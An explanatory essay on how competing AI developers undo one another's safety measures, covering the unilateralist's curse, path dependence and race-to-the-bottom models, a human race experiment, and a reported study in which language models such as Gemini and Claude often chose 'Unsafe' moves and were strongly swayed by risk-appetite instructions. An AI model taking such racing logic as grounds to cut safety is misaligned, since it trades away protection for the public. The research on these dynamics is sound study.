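# How competitors with different values undo AI safety measures, and the role of path dependence

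## What does it mean for rivals to undo a safety measure?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes take steps to lower the risk of harm from it, at some cost to themselves in speed, revenue or capability. A developer may test a model for months longer than its customers would ask, keep the model off the market, turn a customer away, or publish a technique that makes models easier to control. Each of these is a safety measure, and how much it achieves depends partly on what other developers do. Suppose that one company finishes a model that gives unusually good help with laboratory biology, and holds it back for a year while it builds safeguards. Three months later a rival that thinks the danger small releases a model that can do the same things. The first company has kept its word, but anyone who wanted the capability has waited three months for it instead of twelve.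 (If the rival has judged the danger correctly, the early release has done no harm, and the first company has given up sales for nothing.)

### Four routes

In that example, the rival matches a capability that another developer has withheld. Withholding it lowers the risk only while nobody else can supply it, so the protection lasts about as long as the developer's technical lead.

Rivals can also undo a safety measure through displacement, where one developer drops an activity and another takes it up. For example, a company may refuse to sell to a customer whose plans it distrusts, only for the customer to buy from a competitor and go ahead. Displacement can happen faster than matching, because the rival may already have a suitable product. It can also be incomplete, since the customer may have to settle for a worse product, pay more, or give up. If the new supplier watches its customers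 less closely than the old one would have, displacement can leave matters worse than before the refusal.

In both of these cases the measure stays in force but loses its effect. Competition can also make the developer withdraw the measure. Suppose a company has promised six months of testing before each release, while its rivals test for six weeks. Customers move to the newer products, investors ask why, and the company cuts its testing to two months. Its rivals neither interfered with the promise nor objected to it. The company loses whatever protection the extra testing gave, along with its standing to ask others to test for longer.

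The last way rivals can undo a safety measure is by adopting it for different ends. Suppose a developer publishes a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, hoping that everyone will adopt it, and everyone does. The method works whatever the instructions are, so a rival can use it to build a more dependable surveillance tool, or a product that sells better and funds a riskier successor.

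The routes reinforce each other. A rival that takes the business the first developer gives up has more money to match the capability that developer is withholding. Once the rival has matched it, the first developer loses more business for each month it continues to hold back.

### Different values or different estimates

None of this requires malice, or even carelessness. The rival in the opening example may have studied the danger at length. Some rivals differ from the cautious developer in values: in whose interests they count, or in how much weight they give to the liberty of users or to the advantage of one nation over another. Others share its values entirely and have merely reached a different estimate of the risk. (Even rivals who agree on both points may cut precautions, if the contest between them rewards whoever finishes first.)

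In the 1930s and 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when their wishes cannot all come about, provided in each case that somebody wants the difference settled. Two medical researchers may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment works, and more data will help them settle that. Two others may agree about which treatment cures which disease but disagree about which disease should get the money, and more data will do little to resolve their disagreement.

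Among developers with the same goal, a difference in estimates is enough to defeat caution. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out why. Imagine *N* developers, each able to release something whose true value to the world is *V*. None of them knows *V*. Each forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and releases if the estimate comes out above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that a given developer wrongly sees a harmful release as beneficial is 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of them does so is

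1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If a release does harm, with *V* = −1, and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a lone developer would release it by mistake about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is 29 percent with two developers, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten. The group leans towards release even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

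The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a project needs everyone's participation. A pause that works only if all developers join will fail if the most doubtful one refuses.

Because the problem comes from error, the developers can reduce it by pooling their data and reasoning. If they cannot talk, each can lower its own estimate of the release's value, because its decision matters only if everyone else has judged the release a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large this adjustment should be if true values also follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if its original estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The developers can also decide as a group, by majority vote or by almost any rule that picks one decision-maker. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action,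 though it would not make that person's judgment more accurate.

These remedies have limits that matter for AI. Sharing the evidence may spread dangerous knowledge, and people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree. A vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the means because they thought the project unwise, so the result is biased towards going ahead. A participant may also want to vote without accepting the result. The paper also acknowledges that people who defied their peers have often done good, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers.

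When rivals have different values, the remedies mostly fail, because they assume a common good that everyone is trying to estimate. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson concluded that scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, but that full agreement on the facts may not resolve a conflict of attitudes. Better evidence may even worsen the conflict. For example, a government that wants military advantage may want a model more after seeing proof that it is more powerful than expected. Such rivals need a reason to hold back that makes sense given their own values, such as payment, a reciprocal concession, or a rule backed by penalties.

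Most real disputes involve disagreements over both values and facts. Stevenson thought that moral disagreements almost always do, and gave the example of a wage negotiation in which the union and the company want different things and also dispute the cost of living. A rough test is to ask whether a rival would still go ahead if it accepted the cautious developer's estimate of the danger. If it would not, money is better spent on research and shared testing than on enforcement. But a rival with different values has a strong incentive to present its position as a disagreement over facts.

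### Path dependence and Arthur's model

How much an undone measure matters also depends on whether anyone can restore it later. This is a question of path dependence, the idea that early events, even small ones, affect which outcomes remain possible. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which those involved are unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to leave an established course.

The standard model of path dependence comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper published in revised form in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each person who adopts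 one makes it more attractive to the next.

Write *n*A and *n*B for the numbers who have already chosen each. A person with a taste for B gets

*a* + *s*·*n*A from A, and *b* + *s*·*n*B from B,

where *b* is larger than *a*, and *s* is the gain from each earlier adopter. This person goes against taste and takes A when the first sum exceeds the second, which happens when

*n*A − *n*B > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

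Suppose that a taste for B is worth 5 units and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.5 units to its value. People who prefer B will then switch to A once A leads by more than 10 adopters (5/0.5 = 10). If people who prefer A have an equally strong taste for it, they will switch to B once B leads by more than 10.

Until one technology leads by 11 adopters, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running tally of coin tosses. Eventually one side reaches a lead of 11. From then on, both types of adopter choose the leader, and the other technology gains no more adopters. With these numbers, reaching that lead takes 121 adoptions on average, and each technology wins half the time. An observer who knew everyone's tastes and every payoff could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one, because that depends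 on the order of arrival, which may depend on something as minor as whose machine broke first.

Early accidents have a lasting effect here only because the technologies improve with use. If *s* is zero, so that earlier adopters make no difference, nobody ever switches, and the market settles at about half and half whatever the order of arrival. If technologies grow less attractive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, a lead corrects itself.

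The model also shows why timing matters to anyone who wants to change the result. When A leads by 11, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 units is enough to bring people who prefer B back to it. When A leads by 40, the same people need more than 15 units, and the required subsidy rises by half a unit with each new adopter of A. Arthur adds that governments would have difficulty using subsidies to keep both technologies alive, because a small subsidy to the excluded one has no effect, while a large one shifts the market to it and drives out the former leader.

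The winning technology is not necessarily the better one. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster with use. Each person in turn sensibly picks A, so nobody finds out how good B would have become. If the gains from use level off, the two technologies may go on sharing the market. Nobody in Arthur's model owns a technology, sets its price or plans against rivals, and nobody can wait to see what happens before choosing. The model therefore fits customers and programmers choosing among AI systems better than it fits the developers, who set prices, promote their systems and plan against rivals.

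### From keyboards to politics

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the letters to stop the type bars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with the layout, and rival designs with no type bars to jam were coming onto the market. Then touch typing appeared, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for it disappeared.

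David attributes this to three conditions. Keyboards and typists' skills had to match. The whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it. Typists could not easily unlearn what they knew, but manufacturers could change a keyboard at little cost, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He objects that scholars use "path dependence" in two senses. In the broad sense, it means that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. In the narrow sense, which he adopts, each step in a direction makes another step the same way more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. He takes four sources of this process from Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefit of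 doing what others do, and the wish to back the expected winner.

Pierson finds all four in politics, along with a fifth that markets lack. Whoever holds authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a slight advantage can grow into a large one. Mistakes are also harder to correct in politics, because there is no equivalent of price to reveal them, officials think about the next election, and legislative procedures usually make it easier to keep a law than to change it.

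### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have attacked both the example and the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reviewed the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its chief rival, the Dvorak keyboard. This weakens David's story, since a standard that is hard to leave does little harm if it is as good as the alternative. Galbraith and Kay (2025) likewise write that David's article entrenched misconceptions about the keyboard in many people's minds. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 whether participants in experimental markets would stay with an inferior product over time, and found no instance of it.

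The theoretical objection concerns what people could have known. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice proves regrettable, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people failed to take a better course that was both known and feasible. They argue that only the third is a market failure, and that it should be rare because anyone who can see the better course can profit from steering others onto it. They illustrate this with Arthur's own figures, in which B is the better choice for a large market. With 100 adopters to come, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 units on winning over the early ones and A's owner only 1,450, so B's owner could outspend A's.

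Their history of video recorders gives a real example. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Rival VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977, offered a longer recording time, and outsold Betamax within months. Betamax's head start did not lock in the format, even though people wanted to swap tapes.

Pierson grants that the argument has considerable merit for firms choosing products. But he replies that it depends on someone being able to profit from the better course, and that patents and venture capital do not exist for institutions. He also considers unforeseeable mistakes interesting, because historians want to know why things turned out as they did, whether or not anyone was to blame.

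Pierson's reply applies well to safety measures. An owner of technology B will pay early adopters because later adopters will pay the owner. But if a more cautious way of building AI spares the public an accident, the developer that pioneered it cannot charge the public for that benefit. The incentive that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is therefore weak where the benefit goes to outsiders, and much stronger where customers themselves want a safer product. In either case, their work leaves the burden of proof with whoever alleges lock-in, and showing that one technology had a head start does not meet it.

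### Path dependence or mere sequence in AI

Writers on AI use the term "path dependence" loosely. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, noted that it was already being applied to almost any process in which someone could claim to find increasing returns. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies it to "foundational imprints", early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models. Such traces establish path dependence in the broad sense, but the narrow sense also requires evidence that the choices become harder to reverse over time.

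Two imaginary histories show the difference between path dependence and one event merely coming before another. In the first, a company with few safeguards releases a model in March, and a stricter company releases an equally good one in June. Customers can switch suppliers in an afternoon, so by the following year the market looks just as it would have if the stricter company had gone first. In the second, the company with few safeguards spends the fees from its March release on computer chips and uses them to train a stronger model, while outside programmers write software that works only with its system. The stricter company is already behind when it releases its model in June, and the gap widens every month. If it had released in March, its practices might have become the industry's. The second history is path dependent, and would be even if the stricter practices turned out to be pointless.

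A convincing case for path dependence, then, has to show that another outcome was possible at the start, that something small or accidental settled the matter, and that an identifiable mechanism made each later step in the same direction more rewarding than a step back. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) suggests one possible mechanism, in which more powerful hardware, larger models, growing demand and expanding software have reinforced one another. The same reasoning applies to a withdrawn promise. A developer that drops its six months of testing has only changed its policy if it could bring the tests back next year as easily as before. But if by then its testers have left and its customers have built their plans around quick releases, the withdrawal has made the testing harder to restore.

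Self-reinforcing processes can work for or against safety measures. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a common argument against slowing down: the leader's capability gains compound while safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a cautious country gives up its position and gets only what it could have had anyway. The paper replies that early rules also reinforce themselves, because other governments copy them and each adoption makes the rules more useful to the next government. Evidence is needed to determine which process is faster, and the answer may differ between measures.

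## Why does competition lead developers to cut safety?

A company may shorten its testing because its rivals test less, even if it still thinks the danger is just as great. If most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, each competitor can gain by taking slightly more risk than the others, even when all of them would prefer a more careful race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a small mathematical model. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and economists were still extending the model in 2026. Its developers agree exactly about the danger but disagree about who should win, unlike those in the earlier model of mistaken releases, who shared the same values but disagreed about the danger.

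### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Suppose that *n* teams are competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and *μ* (the Greek letter mu), with every value in that range equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

*c* − *s*,

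and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. After that, only the winner's precautions matter. With probability *s* its AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster.

The size of *μ* determines how far a team can make up for low capability by cutting safety. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 1, that lets the least capable possible team match the most capable one working in complete safety. If *μ* is 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap.

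Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams have chosen the same *s*, winning is worth *s* to a team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so its incentive to win is the difference, *se*.

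Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it through a race to the bottom, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until no team would gain by cutting further.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper compares this to AI research at the time, when groups knew what money and people they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, the result changes only if the best rival was ahead by less than *ε*, which happens with probability *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut makes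 its AI more likely to fail, which gives an expected loss of *ε*/*n*.

The gain exceeds the cost when *s* is high, so the teams keep cutting until the two are equal, at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or they stay at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team has gained any advantage, since both made the same cut and each still wins half the races. Had both kept to complete safety, each could have expected a payoff of 0.5, and by racing they reduce it to 0.25. (A team that insisted on complete safety alone would usually lose.)

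### What teams know about one another

Now suppose that each team learns its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's. A weak team knows that it will probably lose, so it gives up little by being reckless. A strong team has more to lose from a disaster of its own making, but has to allow for reckless rivals. The same balance of gain and cost now gives

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Safety rises in a straight line with capability, and the most capable team always wins. On average that team has a capability of *μn*/(*n* + 1), so as long as nobody reaches the ceiling, the probability of disaster is

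1 − *μn*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)].

If every team knows every capability, only the top two matter. Call the gap between them Δ, and suppose the leader has chosen safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then all that its victory would be worth. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays only if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

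The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the most it can afford without provoking a challenge, or at 1 if its lead is at least as large as *e*. The gap between the top two averages *μ*/(*n* + 1), so when *μ* is no larger than *e*, the probability of disaster is

1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)].

When *μ* is larger than *e*, some leads are long enough for complete safety, and the formula gains the term (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*].

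With *μ* = 1, the probabilities of disaster are as follows.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In every row, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Teams that don't know their own capability behave as though it were average. Once a team learns that it is weak, it has little reason to be careful, and its recklessness forces stronger teams to cut safety too. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and even a team with the highest possible capability goes no higher than 0.5, the level it would have chosen without knowing its capability. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. A leader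 that is ahead by 0.05 can go no higher than a safety level of 0.05 without risking its lead.

The middle row shows that publishing everything can be better than keeping each team's knowledge private. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, and a quarter of two-team races produce a lead that long. When capabilities are private, no leader can know that it is so far ahead, and even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.67. At a very low enmity (*e* = 0.01), the formulas give a disaster risk of 0.34 with private information and 0.01 with public information. The private risk stays high because a weak team that wins has beaten only weaker teams, which would have taken even fewer precautions, so it prefers its own risky victory to theirs.

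### More teams

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When teams have no information about capabilities, a small safety cut of *ε* lets a team overtake its best rival with probability *ε*/*μ*, regardless of the number of teams. But with *n* teams, each team's chance of winning without the cut is 1/*n*, so the expected harm from cutting safety falls as *n* grows. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the risk is 0.5 with two teams, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. When capabilities are public, adding teams usually brings the top two closer in capability.

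Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which adding teams can lower the risk. It occurs when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than recklessness for winning. Only weak teams then take risks, and they seldom win against many competitors. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

In two economic models from 2026, competition among more firms also raises risk, though by different mechanisms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing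 even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguished two reasons a company might go too fast: it is competing for the commercial prize, and it counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would destroy every company's business. In the paper's main example, three companies go from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power each may devote to research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 percent.

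Removing the contest first eliminates over 90 percent of that difference in risk. The contest's share is smaller if companies first start to count everyone's losses, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent when the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. These figures describe a scenario, not the actual industry. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, which partly explains the contest's large share.

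### Enmity and different values

Enmity is the quantity in the model that comes closest to a difference in values. A developer may expect a rival's AI to serve a government it fears, or to treat users in ways it finds wrong, and so see little good in the rival's success even if nothing goes technically wrong. The greater the enmity, the more risk the developer will accept to avoid losing. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

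Enmity can come from competition for profit as well as from conflicting values. Two companies with identical ideas about how AI should behave still have some enmity if each wants the profits for itself. An agreement on principles or on profit-sharing would therefore address only one source of enmity. The model combines both into one number, so it cannot show which matters more in a given race.

In the model, every team also has the same enmity towards every other. In practice, a company might be nearly content for one competitor to win but consider another's victory a disaster. It might merge with the first and then race harder against the second. The model also leaves out a team's belief that it would handle the technology more safely than its rivals, which gives even cautious developers a reason to race.

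The model also simplifies the race itself. Only one team can win, which fits a technology that gives the first team a decisive advantage better than it fits a market where several companies sell similar products. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster gives every firm a payoff of zero, so a careful team suffers as much as a careless one. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot slow down after seeing a rival do so, or learn from a small accident that the danger was greater than it thought.

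### When competitors can respond

The conclusion about information changes when firms can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they choose to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the more likely a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and do the same. If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

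Faster monitoring does not always help, though. If each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational enough ever to stop, faster monitoring can tempt each to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped, when both might otherwise have stopped immediately. Only much faster monitoring removes this temptation.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and danger arises only when the best AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies, in which firms respond to the present state of the race. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, and firms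 race if they expect each other to. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that ignorance is safest, because Armstrong and colleagues considered teams that learn who is stronger before making a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh considered teams that learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond. A rule that made companies disclose their pauses could therefore reduce the danger even if publishing a ranking of their capabilities increased it.

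### When the careless player bears the risk

If a disaster harms everyone, each team takes too little care because it bears only part of the harm. One might expect teams to be more careful when each alone bears the harm from its own carelessness. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examined a race of this second kind.

Players in the model choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe development reduces a player's payoff and moves the player forward at speed 1. Unsafe development has no such penalty and moves the player at a higher speed, *v*. Players share a small benefit in every round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A player who always chooses Unsafe has a probability *p* of a personal setback that wipes out all of its gains, and one who chooses it half the time has half that probability. Some players are always safe, some are always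 unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. The mix of strategies changes over time as players imitate those with higher payoffs.

When the prize is close and large, the small benefits hardly matter. Two safe players each expect half the prize. Two unsafe players also expect half of it, but they finish *v* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Measured per round, they do worse than safe players if (1 − *p*)*v* < 1, that is, if

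*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

For safe play to be the more likely to spread, the risk has to be higher still, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Comparing how each type does on average against both types gives the condition

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

With *v* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them a dilemma zone, in which everyone would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe play takes over. At *p* = 0.6, for example, two unsafe players each earn only 60 percent of what two safe players each earn per round. But one unsafe player against a safe opponent earns 120 percent of that amount and leaves the opponent without the prize. Competition can thus lead people to abandon precautions that mainly protect themselves. In races where the prize is close, the result also holds if a setback harms the other players.

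Han and colleagues argue that regulation would do harm below the lower threshold, where everybody gains from the extra speed. Above the upper threshold, players are careful even without regulation. When the prize is far away, players have more to gain from steady earnings and tend to be safe, sometimes so safe that encouraging them to take risks would leave them better off. More competitors widen the dilemma zone.

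The zone also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed players on networks. The results barely changed when everyone had the same number of competitors, but unsafe play became much less common when a few players had many competitors and most had few. This suggests that a regulator might influence a whole industry through a handful of well-connected companies.

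### People in an artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and randomly paired them to play rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

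Unsafe play also paid slightly more in each round, but most of the money was in the prize of 100 units (worth £2) for the player who had gone furthest. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. With the maximum at 90 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

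Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round on, and participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent at 90 percent. The researchers added a 10 percent condition afterwards, in which participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, a difference from the other two conditions that only just reached statistical significance.

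The lack of response to the higher risk is striking because it lowered the players' expected payoffs. If both players always chose Safe, each could expect 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent, and 7 at 90 percent. However, the game does give players a reason not to be completely safe. A player who opens with one unsafe move and is safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of an opponent who is always safe. In a nine-round race under the 90 percent condition, that player wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk of a setback.

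Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. Such exploratory analysis can suggest explanations but is more likely than a registered test to pick up coincidences. The strongest pattern was that people followed their rivals. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high when the rival had just made one, which is consistent with a race to the bottom. But under the type of analysis they had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate fell by about half and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs that played unsafe throughout, rather than from round-by-round retaliation.

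The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. In the fullest version of the main analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this estimate applied to rounds after both players had chosen Safe and was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). The effect was not significant when the analysis left out the player's opening move. The same estimates imply that players who had just been unsafe were, if anything, more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. The experiment supports a fear of falling behind among players who have so far been careful, but it provides little evidence about other players.

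### What an opening move can show

With controls for only the risk condition and personal characteristics, the odds of playing unsafe in later rounds were about a third higher for people who opened with an unsafe move than for other people. Adding controls for the previous round and the state of the race reduced the difference to about a quarter, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

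This could be path dependence. A player who opens with an unsafe move gets half a step ahead and may provoke the rival into an unsafe reply, which provokes another. The same player might have had a much calmer race after a safe opening. If so, a trivial early choice, perhaps made before the player had thought the game through, would have shaped the rest of the race.

But the players chose their own opening moves, so an unsafe opening may reflect a fixed disposition without causing later unsafe play. A competitive or impatient person is likely to play unsafe in the first round and again in the sixth, whatever happens in between. The gamble task does not rule this out, since a person can be cautious with money and still hate to lose to a rival. The smaller estimate in the fuller analysis does not rule it out either, because the estimate would shrink if the opening worked through the rival's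 replies, but also if later moves reflected the same disposition.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having a computer pick each player's opening move at random. Competitive people would then be equally common among those who started safe and those who started unsafe, so any later difference would have to come from the opening move. The existing data allow a weaker test, which is whether players responded in round two to their rival's first move. Players were paired at random, so a player's character cannot explain the rival's first move, and a response to it would be good evidence of influence. The published analysis instead combines all rounds from the second on, when players have already begun to affect each other, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting its results as causal.

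Even if the opening clearly affected later play, that would establish path dependence only in the broad sense that Pierson criticised. The narrow sense requires that reversing course become harder over time. In this game it never does, because a player who returns to safety gives up the same half step of progress in any round, however many unsafe moves came before.

### Language models in the same race

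In August 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han joined a group of researchers in Vietnam to compare these players with language models, the AI systems that produce text. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the two-player game under the same rules, each against a copy of itself. The share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds was:

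| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models (Google) | 73–83% |

Every player faced the same incentives, so the wide range shows that the structure of a race does not determine behaviour by itself. Players with similar averages could also behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human participants showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano kept to three mostly safe ones in 95 percent of its races. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

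Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did. It was unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent, while human behaviour hardly changed between the two higher of the three risk levels. Claude's behaviour was closer to what Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model predicts for players who reliably copy the most successful strategy. The model predicts about 99 percent unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest.

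The rival's previous move was the most useful of five facts for predicting a person's next move, with 48 percent of the weight in a statistical model fitted to people's choices. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, at 51 percent, while GPT-5-nano's moves depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. The two OpenAI models also played races with three, four and five competitors, and neither model's share of unsafe moves rose steadily as competitors were added. The shares were 16, 27 and 22 percent respectively for GPT-5-nano, and 84, 87 and 84 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. These results do not refute the theoretical models in which more teams raise the risk, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

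A language model can also produce a plausible series of moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this understanding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside their main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. When the researchers gave a model the correct arithmetic for each choice, its unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the game had not changed.

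Instructions had a far larger effect. The researchers told each model that it represented an executive with a given appetite for risk, on a six-step scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, appetite for risk, as shown by their choice of gambles, had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015).

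## How much does one developer's restraint achieve if its rivals do not follow?

A developer that takes more care than its rivals lowers the danger from its own work, but it also makes it easier for them to win. They may become more careful because they have less need to hurry, or they may win with whatever precautions they already had. These outcomes can differ greatly in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's score is its capability minus its safety level.

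### One careful leader

Armstrong and colleagues analyzed only the case where every team follows its equilibrium strategy. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, extends their model to the case where one team does not.

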